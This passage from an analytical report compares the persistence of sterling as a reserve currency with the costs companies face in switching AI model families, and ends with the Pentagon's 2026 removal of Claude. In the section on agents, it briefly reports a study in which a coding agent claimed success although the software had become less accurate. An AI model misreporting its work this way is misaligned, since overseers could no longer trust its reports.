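For example, if m is 0.4 and the smaller country has half as many people as the larger one, then n / (1 − n) is 0.5 and the limit is 0.2. Once people from different countries meet more than a fifth as often as people from the same country do, residents of the smaller country gain by accepting the larger country's currency. If the countries were the same size, the limit would be 0.4.

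Matsuyama and colleagues then assume that people follow rules of thumb and only occasionally reconsider them. As trade between the countries grows past the limit, a few residents of the smaller country start accepting foreign money. Others see them doing well and copy them, which makes the foreign money more useful to everyone else. As in Krugman's model, a gradual change in trade can lead people to switch currencies completely.

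In Matsuyama and colleagues' model, the smaller country's currency is more likely than the larger country's to become the international one when the supply of money is high enough. They find this result unsatisfactory and blame it on their assumption that a person can hold only one item at a time. The model also has no exchange rates, since people always swap one unit for one unit. It therefore leaves out the fear of devaluation, one of the main reasons central banks sold sterling in 1931.

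### Trade or the size of the economy?

*International Trade and Currency Exchange* (Rey, 1999) argues that currencies cost less to exchange in a busy market, and that the volume in each market depends on the pattern of trade. A large economy that trades relatively little therefore does not create much demand for its currency abroad. In the 1900s the American economy was nearly twice the size of Britain's, and sterling was still clearly dominant. According to Rey, however, British merchandise exports remained larger than American ones until the 1950s.

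If trade is the right measure of when the United States overtook Britain, the dollar displaced sterling with much less delay than is usually claimed. Britain still led on that measure for much of that time, so people who used sterling were not staying with something worse.

Economists disagree about when the United States overtook Britain in trade. The bond study by Chitu and colleagues puts the United States ahead by 1913, but Krugman's figures, which include both exports and imports, put Britain slightly ahead that year. Chinn and Frankel write in *Will the Euro Eventually Surpass the Dollar as Leading International Reserve Currency?* that American exports first passed British exports during the First World War but did not stay well ahead until the Second. The dollar first led in reserves in the mid-1920s, so if the earlier dates are right, it followed American trade fairly quickly. Rey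 dates the American lead in exports to about 25 years after the dollar first led in reserves, which would be hard to explain by trade alone.

One possible answer is that Rey's model concerns currency trading, not reserves. Different currencies can fill different roles at the same time. Before 1914, gold filled the official roles while private traders used sterling. Krugman notes that until 1974 some small Persian Gulf states set their oil prices in dollars but required payment in sterling. He also doubts that exporters in industrial countries choose an invoice currency based much on what everyone else uses. They mostly invoiced in their own or the customer's currency, whereas sellers of raw materials worldwide used dollars. Network effects may therefore have been strong in some uses of sterling and weak in others.

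### How long shares take to adjust

The theories explain why a currency might persist, but not for how many years. To estimate this, Chinn and Frankel examined how much each currency's share of central bank reserves depended on its share the year before. They used data from 1973 to 1998. In simplified form, their equation is:

share this year = ρ × share last year + the effects of other causes

The other causes include the size of the economy behind the currency, confidence in the currency's value and the size of its financial centre. The closer ρ is to 1, the more slowly shares respond to them.

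The half-life formula used for customers also applies here, and a ρ of 0.9 gives a half-life of 6.6 years. This is the time it takes to halve the gap between a currency's actual share and the share that the other causes would eventually produce. For example, if a currency has 60% of reserves but the other causes support only 20%, its share falls to 40% after one half-life and to 30% after two.

*Stability or Upheaval?* (Eichengreen, Chiţu and Mehl, 2015) estimates ρ at 0.927 for 1947 to 2013 and reports that Chinn and Frankel's linear estimate was the same. That gives a half-life of about nine years. A slightly higher ρ would give a much longer half-life, 14 years at 0.95 and 34 years at 0.98.

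Sterling's last decline was faster than these averages. Its share of reserves fell from 20% in 1965 to 4.2% in 1973, according to IMF figures cited by Chinn and Frankel. That is a rate of halving about every three and a half years, although the 1967 devaluation caused part of the fall.

Chinn and Frankel expected both tipping and inertia. They thought that shares would respond most to fundamentals when two currencies were nearly level, and much less when one was far ahead. A linear equation cannot capture this, so they also used a version that replaces the share with the logarithm of share / (1 − share). In that version, a small improvement in fundamentals eventually moves a share of 50% about five times as far as it moves a share of 5%. A small change in fundamentals can therefore cause a large switch between currencies, but the switch can still take many years because ρ slows every movement.

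Chinn and Frankel's data contained no change of leader; the closest event was the German mark passing the pound for second place. Because the sample was so small, they openly built many prior assumptions into their equations. Their work is therefore better evidence of slow adjustment under a secure leader than of what happens when a leader falls.

### Why high inertia doesn't prove network effects

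A ρ of 0.9 measures inertia but doesn't identify its cause. Eichengreen and colleagues point out that reserve managers may keep a currency out of habit, or because no other currency can supply reserves on the scale they need. Network effects can also exist without much persistence, because users who all value using the same currency may still move together to another one the next year if they can coordinate.

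The regressions in *Stability or Upheaval?* show how ρ can mislead. When Eichengreen and colleagues leave out economic size and confidence in the currency, ρ is 0.992, which means a half-life of 86 years. When they include both, ρ falls to 0.927 and the half-life to nine years, although the central banks' behaviour is the same in both cases. The first figure is so high because a large economy usually remains large the next year, so last year's share picks up part of the effect of economic size when size is left out.

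Other slow-changing causes, such as military alliances and currency controls, may also last for decades. If an equation omits them, its estimate of inertia will include some of their influence, so the nine-year half-life may still be too long as an estimate of habit or switching costs.

### Inertia and network effects after 1973

Eichengreen and colleagues tried to separate inertia from network effects over a longer period. They extended the reserve data back to 1947 to include the dollar's postwar rise, and compared the years before and after 1973, when the major industrial countries gave up the fixed exchange rates of the Bretton Woods system. They measured inertia by ρ and network effects by each country's share of world output, on the theory that people trade more often with a large country and so have more reason to use its currency.

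The table below gives their estimates. The half-lives and the long-run effects for the two shorter periods are calculated from those estimates. The "size effect" is the change in a currency's share of reserves, in percentage points, when the issuing country's share of world output rises by one standard deviation.

| Period | Inertia (ρ) | Half-life | Size effect within the year | Size effect in the long run |
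|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–72 | 0.758 | 2.5 years | 5.8 | 24 |
| 1973–2013 | 0.954 | 14.7 years | 0.8 | 18 |
| Whole period | 0.927 | 9.1 years | 1.5 | 21 |

On these figures, inertia strengthened and network effects weakened after 1973. Eichengreen and colleagues think network effects weakened because it became easier to move between currencies. Swap markets grew, hedging instruments multiplied and information about exchange rates improved, so holding a less common currency became less inconvenient for a central bank. They compare this to open standards in computing, which let users change products without losing their data.

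Their explanation for the rise in inertia is that serious doubts about sterling made reserve managers question their habits before 1973, whereas the dollar has mostly avoided such doubts since then. If this is right, the half-life of nearly 15 years is partly due to managers having had little reason to switch. It would therefore be a mistake to apply it to a leading AI model family that users already consider worse than a rival.

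Network effects also appear to have weakened less in the long-run column. The effect of size within a single year fell by 86%, but the long-run effect fell only from about 24 points to 18, because it equals the first-year effect divided by 1 − ρ, and ρ rose. These long-run figures are imprecise, since a small error in ρ changes them considerably. Still, size could matter nearly as much as before but take longer to have its effect.

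The estimates for 1947–72 also rest on only 42 observations of four currencies. The data for the French franc and the German mark begin in 1970, so the estimates mostly describe sterling and the dollar. Economic size is an imperfect measure of network effects, because a large economy can issue more safe debt for central banks to hold, which would make its currency attractive even if nobody else used it.

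The results held up in many of the checks that Eichengreen and colleagues tried, including one that used data on the reserves of a group of advanced economies. But when they used the logarithmic version of the equation, neither the rise in inertia nor the fall in network effects was statistically significant. The largest break in the data also came in 1960, when American debts to foreign monetary authorities first exceeded the American gold stock, rather than in 1973.

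In the same study, devaluations were associated with a fall of about 2 percentage points in a currency's share of reserves within the year, and about 24 points in the long run, even after Eichengreen and colleagues removed the direct effect of exchange rates on the shares. Most policies meant to promote a currency had no clear effect. Governments did not choose any of these policies at random, so these associations may not be causal. Still, sterling's repeated devaluations between 1947 and 1976 are a plausible reason for its decline, and one that has little to do with the dollar's merits.

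### Financial markets

Explanations other than network effects could also account for sterling's persistence, even if each user ignored what the others did. One is that New York was a worse place to borrow and invest than London until American financial markets developed.

Chitu and colleagues studied government bonds between the wars and concluded that the development of American financial markets did the most to help the dollar overcome sterling's head start. This evidence is important because it comes from the period when the dollar first caught up. It suggests that sterling had a real advantage as the incumbent, but that a challenger could overcome it by offering a better market.

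The postwar reserve data give less support. Eichengreen and colleagues added two measures of financial development to their equations, the volume of foreign exchange trading and the value of the stock market relative to the economy. Neither had a statistically significant effect. The trading data were available only from 1973, though, and Eichengreen and colleagues could not tell whether finance didn't matter or the sample was too small. A stock market's value is also a loose measure of what a central bank needs, which is a large supply of safe bonds it can sell quickly.

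Coppola and co-authors argue that borrowers prefer to issue debt in the currency with the largest supply of safe, liquid, short-term assets backed by a government. Each new issue makes that currency's debt more liquid, which attracts further issues. They relate this to the Dutch florin, to sterling and to the transition to the dollar. The theory combines the two explanations, since government debt gives a currency its initial advantage and a network effect then reinforces it. Evidence that financial development mattered is therefore not always evidence against network effects.

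A good financial centre isn't enough to keep a currency dominant, though. Chinn and Frankel observe that London remained the leading centre for foreign exchange trading despite the pound's small role.

### Controls and political ties

After the Second World War, many holders of sterling would have preferred dollars or goods but could not easily switch. In 1947 sterling made up more than 80% of the foreign exchange reserves in Eichengreen and colleagues' data, mostly because Britain's allies had accepted it as payment for wartime supplies.

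British regulations limited how holders could spend sterling or convert it into dollars. Members of the sterling area could spend some of their "blocked" balances within the area but could not use them to buy dollars. A second group, mainly European countries, could use sterling to pay each other and the sterling area, but not the dollar area. Only some balances, such as those earned by dollar-area countries, were freely convertible into dollars. Many holders were also Commonwealth members or former allies, and hesitated to improve their own reserves at Britain's expense.

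These restrictions fit Avaro's view that Britain had a captive market. But they did not keep sterling in first place for long, and by the early 1950s the dollar made up more than half of identified reserves. The restrictions better explain why sterling still had a large share in the 1950s and 1960s than why the dollar had not displaced it earlier.

Eichengreen and colleagues suggest that the obstacles to selling sterling may account for some of the inertia in their estimates. If so, we would expect inertia to be highest before 1973, when the controls were in force, but their estimate for those years is much lower than for the years afterwards. Perhaps the dollar's rapid gains outweighed the effect of the controls, or perhaps 42 observations are too few to tell.

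### Military alliances

Security could also influence the choice of currency. *Mars or Mercury?* (Eichengreen, Mehl and Chitu, 2017) compares economic and geopolitical motives for that choice, using the reserves of 19 countries before the First World War. The period had many alliances, and there are unusually good records of which currencies central banks held.

They find that both motives mattered. A military alliance raised the share of a country's reserves held in its ally's currency by about 30 percentage points. For instance, a central bank that would otherwise have held 20% of its reserves in francs would hold about 50% if its government were allied with France. This isn't a network effect, because the central bank's reason for holding francs doesn't depend on how many other countries hold them.

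Alliances often come with loans, as Russia's alliance with France did, so the estimate may include some of the effect of lending. It also uses data from before 1914, so it can't be used to work out how many years alliances prolonged sterling's role after that. Still, it shows that currency shares in the sterling era could reflect diplomacy as well as traders' convenience.

### Only one full transition

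It is hard to choose between these explanations mainly because modern history offers only one full change of leading international currency. *Stability or Upheaval?* uses 271 observations, but they include only the last part of that change. Another thirty years of dollar dominance would add many observations but little evidence about how a leading currency loses its place.

Older examples of one currency displacing another don't help much. Matsuyama and colleagues mention the Byzantine solidus, which the Arab dinar partly replaced in the seventh century, and the Florentine florin, which gave way to the Venetian ducat. These coins contained gold, so people had a reason to accept them even if they doubted that others would. There are also no comparable figures on how many people used each coin.

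Economists disagree about what happened in the one modern case of a leading currency being displaced. Chinn and Frankel cite a measure of foreign-owned liquid assets in which sterling holdings were twice the size of dollar holdings in 1940 and half their size in 1945. In reserve data from Eichengreen and colleagues, sterling was still far ahead in 1947. The two measures cover different holders, but anyone testing a theory of tipping would see a very different event depending on which they used.

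The theories also fit more than one version of the history. Krugman believed in 1984 that sterling remained the more important medium of exchange between the wars, and perhaps even in the late 1940s. He considered this inertia the most impressive fact about its decline. Eichengreen and Flandreau have since shown that the dollar and sterling were close rivals in reserves during the 1920s. Krugman's model with many countries fits this finding better than a theory that allowed only one leading currency would, because it allows two vehicle currencies to coexist. He gave the period between the wars as an example.

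A better test would follow individual users. If network effects kept a central bank in sterling, it should have become more likely to leave after its main trading partners left, even if its own switching costs and its relations with Britain had not changed. If switching costs kept it there, its partners' departure should have made little difference. Data on separate countries, like those in *Mars or Mercury?*, suit this test better than world totals. The countries would still not be fully independent cases, because the same wars and financial crises affected many of them at once. When several central banks leave a currency in the same year, they may be following each other or all reacting to the same devaluation.

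## What must a company redo when it changes AI model family?

A company can start using a rival's model without waiting for others to do the same, so its main obstacle is the work of switching. This ranges from changing a few lines of code to months of work, depending largely on how the company uses the model.

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) covers projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, whose developers had to replace a model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was withdrawing. The table gives the median size across 3,931 such changes.

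| How the application uses the model | Share of changes | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Agents or tools | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Search through stored documents | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

In a smaller sample that two people checked by hand, prompt-only applications still needed about 7 lines, and the other kinds needed 224 to 411. Most of these projects stayed with the same developer, so a move to another family would probably take more. Lines of code are also a poor measure of the total work, because a one-line change can require weeks of testing.

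### Interface code and prompts

Any company that has built a model into its own software has interface code, which sends requests in the format the developer's API requires and reads the replies. To change family, the company has to open an account with the new developer, replace the model's name and remove settings the new model doesn't support. In 94% of Kim's cases, programmers had to edit source code because they had written the model's name directly into it.

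Settings can stop working even when a company stays with the same model family. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the "temperature", which controls how random a model's replies are.

Some companies send their requests through a gateway, a program that translates between different developers' formats. Kim concludes that a gateway makes the change smaller, but the median change was 20 lines in the 3% of projects that already had one and 8 lines in the rest. Perhaps projects with gateways are more complicated.

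The interface code also carries the prompt, the written instructions that go with each request. Companies refine their prompts over months, and wording that suits one model may not suit another. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss on programming tests. OpenAI's o3 solved 92% of the problems in one test with a prompt written for the earlier GPT-4o, and 98% with a prompt tuned for o3. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 69% with a prompt tuned for GPT-5, and 79% with its own best prompt.

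These losses matter less when the new model is much better. On a harder test, GPT-4o solved 5% of the problems, while o3 solved 49% with the same prompt and 56% with an adapted one. A company that switched models but kept its old prompt would have got about 85% of the improvement.

Other studies find smaller losses on average. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that a prompt tuned for one model lowered other models' accuracy on a language test by an average of 1.4%. But the effect can vary widely between prompts. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite made five of seven other models worse at chess puzzles, while one tuned for a model called Jev improved all seven.

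Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, studied prompts that Amazon uses to extract product details from shop listings. The task description usually carried over to a new model, but the rules about output format and the conventions specific to each developer often did not. Prompts reused unchanged scored about 0.5 to 1.5 points lower on the study's 100-point accuracy measure than adapted text prompts.

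Adapting a prompt by hand takes an estimated 60 person-days per model. The estimate is the same for all five models listed, so it is probably rough. Adapted prompts can also cost more to run. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the adapted text prompt raised the score by 0.6 points but increased the cost of each request from about 5 cents to 16 cents.

### Test suites

Before a company uses a new model with customers, it has to check the model's answers on the company's own kind of work. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint did this for a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The service ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement.

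Verint started with the models that had passed its internal review. It dropped two open models from OpenAI because they could not follow the output format the service needed. It then compared the rest with Claude 3 Haiku on accuracy, refusals, speed and style, using public test questions and its own customer-service questions.

An automated grader did much of the marking but made too many mistakes to use alone. On Verint's own questions, the best grader accepted about 90% of the correct answers but also 38% of the wrong ones. Three people marked 146 answers by hand so the team could allow for the grader's errors. Verint can reuse that work, which should make its next migration cheaper.

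Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the most accurate answers, but Verint chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as its main replacement and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for work that involves reading files. Qwen cost less and was available in more of the regions where Verint has customers. The old prompt, written for Claude, worked about as well on Nova 2 Lite as the rewritten versions did. Changing family therefore took Verint little work on prompts, though it required a lot of testing.

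A company that stays with its supplier also has to test its prompts when it moves to a newer model. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of Tursio, whose search application turns plain-language questions into database queries. Its prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. In one failure, the newer models took a column called TIMES_LATE to be about dates. After Tursio rewrote the prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

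A company still needs to test a new model before its customers use it, even if the model's average scores are better, because it may do worse on the tasks the company's product depends on. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive GPT models the same 900 questions, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose on all three of their tests, but the newer model did reliably worse on 5% to 8% of the questions. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, average scores fell on two of the three tests.

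### Tool definitions and agent software

Some of this work is needed only if a company uses agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. An agent needs tool definitions, which describe the actions it can take, such as searching a database or editing a file. It also needs a harness, the common name for the software around the model that carries out those actions, reports errors and controls when the agent stops. Shared connection standards reduce the work of rewriting tool definitions, but the harness can still suit one model better than another.

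*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in several harnesses. The table shows how many of 63 difficult command-line tasks two of those models completed in the four harnesses that ran both.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |

A company that replaced GPT with Claude in PI would have completed 19 fewer tasks, half as many as before. The same change in OpenHands would have looked like an improvement, but that difference was only five tasks and could easily be chance. The drop in PI is much harder to explain that way.

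Small design choices cause many of these differences. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the agent for good. GPT usually set its own limits and did well with PI. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. It ended 48 runs by the Chinese model Kimi K3 because the model kept sending an edit command with a required part missing.

So a rival model that is better in general can still do worse in a particular company's software, and the company then has to change its harness too or give up some of the gain. The new harness doesn't have to be the developer's own. OpenAI's Codex never gave GPT its best score in these tests, though Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of the three sets of tasks.

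Choosing a harness that works reasonably well with many models might make a later switch easier. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran agents 52,168 times and also found that the best harness depended on the model and the task. But one harness, OpenCode, performed best overall across the models.

### Fine-tuned models and stored embeddings

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a company's own examples. A company that switches from GPT to another developer's model can reuse its examples but not its fine-tuned model. It has to fine-tune and test a new one, or find a prompt that makes a model good enough without fine-tuning.

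A company with a fine-tuned OpenAI model will eventually need to replace it even if it stays with OpenAI, because OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model when it retires the model underneath. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, and even existing customers will be unable to start new training there after 6 January 2027.

Some companies also use "soft prompts", which are learned sets of numbers that do the job of written instructions. *Don't Start Over*, by Zhao, Gao and colleagues, explains that soft prompts tailored to individual users become obsolete when the model changes and normally need retraining.

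A company that uses embeddings to search documents or compare texts has to process every stored document again if it changes its embedding model. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text. The company stores one for each passage, and when a user asks a question, its software finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, so a question processed by the new model can't be matched to passages processed by the old one.

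But the embedding model and the model that writes the answers are separate products, so a company can leave GPT for Claude and keep its OpenAI embeddings. This works because the search returns ordinary text that any model can read. The two models can also be retired at different times. OpenAI's 2026 *Deprecation notice* to customers listed many models for shutdown, but according to a correction, the embedding model text-embedding-3-small was not among them.

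### Security review, contracts and staff habits

A new supplier may handle confidential data, so lawyers and security staff usually have to approve it. Verint checks models for bias, privacy risks, licence terms and where they process data, and these checks ruled out many candidates before any testing. The amount of review depends on how a company buys the model. A company that moves from Claude to GPT within Amazon's cloud may need less, because it keeps the same security controls.

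A company that switches before its contract ends may have to pay for two products at once. Suppose it has 100 seats at $20 a month and six months left on the contract. It owes the remaining $12,000 whether it switches or not. If it moves its staff now to a rival that also charges $20, it pays the rival another $12,000 over those six months, so switching now costs $12,000 more than waiting until the contract ends. Companies that pay only by the token, or out of a general cloud commitment, can usually avoid this cost.

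Employees have the most to relearn when they use the developer's application directly, because they have learned what to ask, which answers to distrust and where the application keeps their files. People can also become attached to a particular model. VentureBeat described a passionate movement of users who fought to keep GPT-4o, though this is better evidence about consumers than about office workers. When the model is built into a company's own product, users may not know which family it belongs to and have little to relearn.

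### Developers retire their models every year or two

When a developer retires an AI model, requests to it fail, and every company still using it has to move to something else. Sterling had no expiry date, so a central bank could hold it for decades without reviewing the decision. The table shows the developers' retirement policies, with Google's as Kim describes it.

| Developer | Notice | Recent example |
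|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised versions, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: notice in June 2026, shutdown on 11 December 2026 |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: notice in November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 |
| Google | An "earliest" shutdown date for generally available models, and at least 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash: shutdown on 1 June 2026, after a postponement from March |

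OpenAI makes exceptions to its usual notice period for safety and legal concerns. But in October 2026 it gave only three months' notice that it was retiring GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, without citing either reason in its list of retirements.

Judging by the dates in their names, GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months before retirement and Claude Opus 4.5 just under 15. Anthropic promises to keep most of its current models available for at least a year after release. Verint has faced this cycle about every 12 months, for every product built on the retired model. Some customers can delay the cycle, because Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude on its Bedrock service and OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity that keeps an old model running.

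### When is switching worth the cost?

Companies have to do some of this work anyway when a model retires, and that work should not count against the rival. A company should therefore switch if

monthly gain × months the lead is expected to last > migration cost − work due anyway

A company that switches to the rival gains from lower fees or better work. If that gain is worth $15,000 a month and the migration costs $120,000, the company breaks even after eight months. If it expects the rival's lead to last only five months, it should stay with its current model family.

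If the provider is about to retire the old model, the company will have to test a replacement whether it leaves or stays. If that testing makes up $80,000 of the $120,000, leaving costs only $40,000 more than staying. The company then breaks even after 2.7 months, so a five-month lead is long enough to recover the extra cost.

The gain starts only when the migration is finished, so a two-month project uses up two months of the lead. A company that tests both the rival's model and the old supplier's newest one pays for some of the testing twice. If that adds $20,000, the break-even point moves to four months.

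The third detail is probably the most important. Once the supplier is retiring the old model, the company can no longer keep it, so it should compare the rival with that supplier's newest model. If the newest model is nearly as good as the rival and reduces the gain from switching to $5,000 a month, the company again needs eight months to recover $40,000.

Few companies in Kim's sample left their supplier when it retired a model, although the rule suggests that this is when they should be most likely to leave. Of the 2,236 changes in which developers named the new model, only 8% were moves to another supplier. In another 16%, developers added a second supplier and kept the first.

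One reason may be that many developers acted late. Kim estimates that 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date, and someone repairing a broken application will probably choose the nearest replacement. Of the developers who moved before the shutdown, 13% changed supplier, compared with 7% of those who moved afterwards. Kim treats these rates as similar, though the difference is in the expected direction. Longer notice seems to help developers act in time. After OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, only about one in seven made the change late.

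The sample also consists of public projects, many of them small. A hobbyist with a modest bill gains almost nothing from a slightly better model, so even a little migration work is a good reason to stay. Verint, which handles millions of chats a month, took the opportunity to leave Claude. The 8% figure is therefore weak evidence about large business customers, though it shows that a forced change of model doesn't always lead to a change of family.

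The rule does not help an organisation that has to leave whatever the cost, as in the Pentagon's removal of Claude.

### What companies report about migrating

In January and February 2026, the software company Zapier surveyed 542 American executives and other decision-makers whose organisations paid for at least one AI product (Flanigan, 2026, *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations*). Two thirds had tried to migrate between AI platforms. Of those, 42% said the migration went smoothly, and 58% said it failed or took significantly more effort than expected.

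Zapier has a commercial interest in this result because it sells software that connects applications to AI models from different developers, and the article recommends that software as the way to avoid such problems. The survey also asked about AI vendors in general, so some respondents may have described changing a transcription service or sales tool rather than moving from GPT to Claude.

The 58% includes both companies that abandoned their migration and stayed with their old supplier, and companies that left but took longer to do so, for example three weeks instead of one. The article doesn't give separate figures for the two groups.

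In the same survey, 89% of respondents thought they could change vendor within four weeks, and 54% thought they could do it within five working days. Flanigan presents this as overconfidence, but many of these people had already tried. Even if everyone who doubted that four weeks was enough had attempted a migration, at least 83% of those who had attempted one thought four weeks was enough. By the same reasoning, at least 70% of those who reported trouble thought four weeks was enough.

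The executives may have learned from the first attempt, or they may underestimate work that others do. Either way, the survey doesn't show that switching usually takes many months. It is better evidence that problems are common than that those problems keep companies from leaving.

### AI agents raise some costs and lower others

An agent that works for a company for months builds up notes on projects, records of past decisions and routines for recurring jobs. A model from another family can read these if the company keeps them as ordinary text in its own systems, but the company may have to export or rebuild them if the supplier keeps them.

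Some new products leave more of this to the supplier. In September 2026 OpenAI released a test version of its Agents API, which manages an agent's long-running sessions, condenses the record of earlier work and recovers from failures. A company that relies on these functions has to replace them when it leaves. But OpenAI also decided to withdraw some products that tied customers to it. It scheduled its stored prompts, testing dashboard and Agent Builder for shutdown on 30 November 2026, and advised customers to move their prompts into their own code.

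There is little direct evidence on how much accumulated memory makes it harder to leave a model family. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports that when researchers switched an agent between GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek, its compliance rate after being put under pressure changed by only 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points. This is fairly reassuring, but compliance is a narrow measure, and a company would also want to know whether the agent still did its job as well.

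Agents have reduced the time and labor needed to rewrite software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how he moved Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript code, to another programming language in 11 days. The project had about 535,000 lines, and Claude did the work under one engineer's supervision. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, a November 2026 article in Engineer's Codex, GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of it with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

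Both projects were far larger than a typical change of model family. Even the fine-tuned applications in Kim's sample needed a median of only 693 added lines. AI agents can probably write that code very cheaply, but writing it was seldom the main expense. Developers credited an AI coding assistant on 43% of the changes Kim studied, yet the median change still came 39 days after the old model's shutdown date. A shortage of programming time is unlikely to explain much of that delay.

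Automation could save more work on prompts. Venkataraman and colleagues built a system that tries different versions of a prompt on the new model and keeps the best one. Its prompts performed as well as those written by experts, and it needed about 2 days of human work instead of an estimated 60.

Testing is harder to hand over to agents. Engineers can check a program like Bun by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and looking for differences. When a company changes model, many answers are supposed to differ, and someone has to decide which differences are improvements. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with software that agents adapted to run on another type of chip. In one case the agent reported success although the software had become less accurate, then misdiagnosed the cause.

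Agents also make it cheaper to stay with the same family. OpenAI's Codex, for example, will update a customer's project on request to use the replacement model OpenAI recommends. In the earlier example, the company needed $80,000 of testing for any new model and $40,000 of extra work to change family. If agents halve the cost of testing, the company saves $40,000 whether it stays or leaves, so it still breaks even on changing family after 2.7 months. If agents cut the extra work to $10,000, it breaks even in less than a month. If moving an agent's memory and routines adds $60,000 to the original $40,000, it takes nearly seven months to break even.

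The net effect therefore probably differs between companies. Those that keep their prompts, tests and records in their own systems should find it easier to leave as agents improve. A company whose supplier runs long-lived agents for it could find it harder, even though the code connecting it to the model now takes almost no work to rewrite.

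## How quickly have organisations left a model family when they had no choice?

A company may be slow to leave its AI supplier because moving is difficult or because it doesn't much want to. When a government orders an organisation to leave, the second reason largely disappears, and the time taken depends mainly on the work involved and how much staff can delay. The US government gave its own military such an order in 2026.

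### The order to remove Claude

In November 2024 Anthropic announced an alliance with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments. According to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), the three companies planned to bring Claude to defence and intelligence agencies on systems certified for classified information. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings until early 2026. OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models ran only on the military's unclassified systems.

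The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. During negotiations, an official admitted that replacing Claude quickly would be hard because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for suppliers from hostile countries. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to do so. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the US military used Claude in that war.

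Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the deadline then moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave military units 180 days, which moved the date to 2 September. On 2 April she signed an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days and left out the earlier description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

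CBS News reported that the March memo applied to systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and to contractors' work for the Pentagon. Davies could exempt critical national security work where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters (*Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, The Star, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the order |
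|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth and Trump order the removal | 0 |
| 1 May | Seven companies agree to supply AI for classified networks | 63 |
| 27 August | Hegseth's original deadline | 181 |
| 10 September | An official puts the classified work already moved at about 90% | 195 |
| 29 September | Final deadline | 214 |
| 5 October | An official confirms that use of Anthropic's products has ended | 220 |

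The removal therefore took a little over seven months. Genbeta, summarising a BBC report, says nobody has explained why it finished more than a month late. The April memo explains most of that delay, since the Pentagon was at most six days late when measured against the final deadline.

The 90% figure comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). If the work had left Claude at a steady proportional rate, its half-life would have been about 59 days. The real rate was probably uneven, because few replacements were ready in the first two months.

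Accounts also conflict over when Claude was replaced in Maven, the Palantir system the military uses to analyse intelligence and choose targets. Michael said on 10 September that all Maven work had moved "months ago". But former officials and contractors told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in late September, and Genbeta reports that Claude was still part of Maven after the August deadline. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a reason to present the move as nearly complete. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous. Perhaps Maven's main functions had moved while some older workflows still relied on Claude, but neither account confirms this or rules it out.

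### The courts did not stop the move

On 27 August, the day Hegseth's original deadline would have expired, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation and ordered the Pentagon to remove it. In *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, the blogger CDR Salamander (2026) quotes news reports of the ruling, including one that said it ended the standoff.

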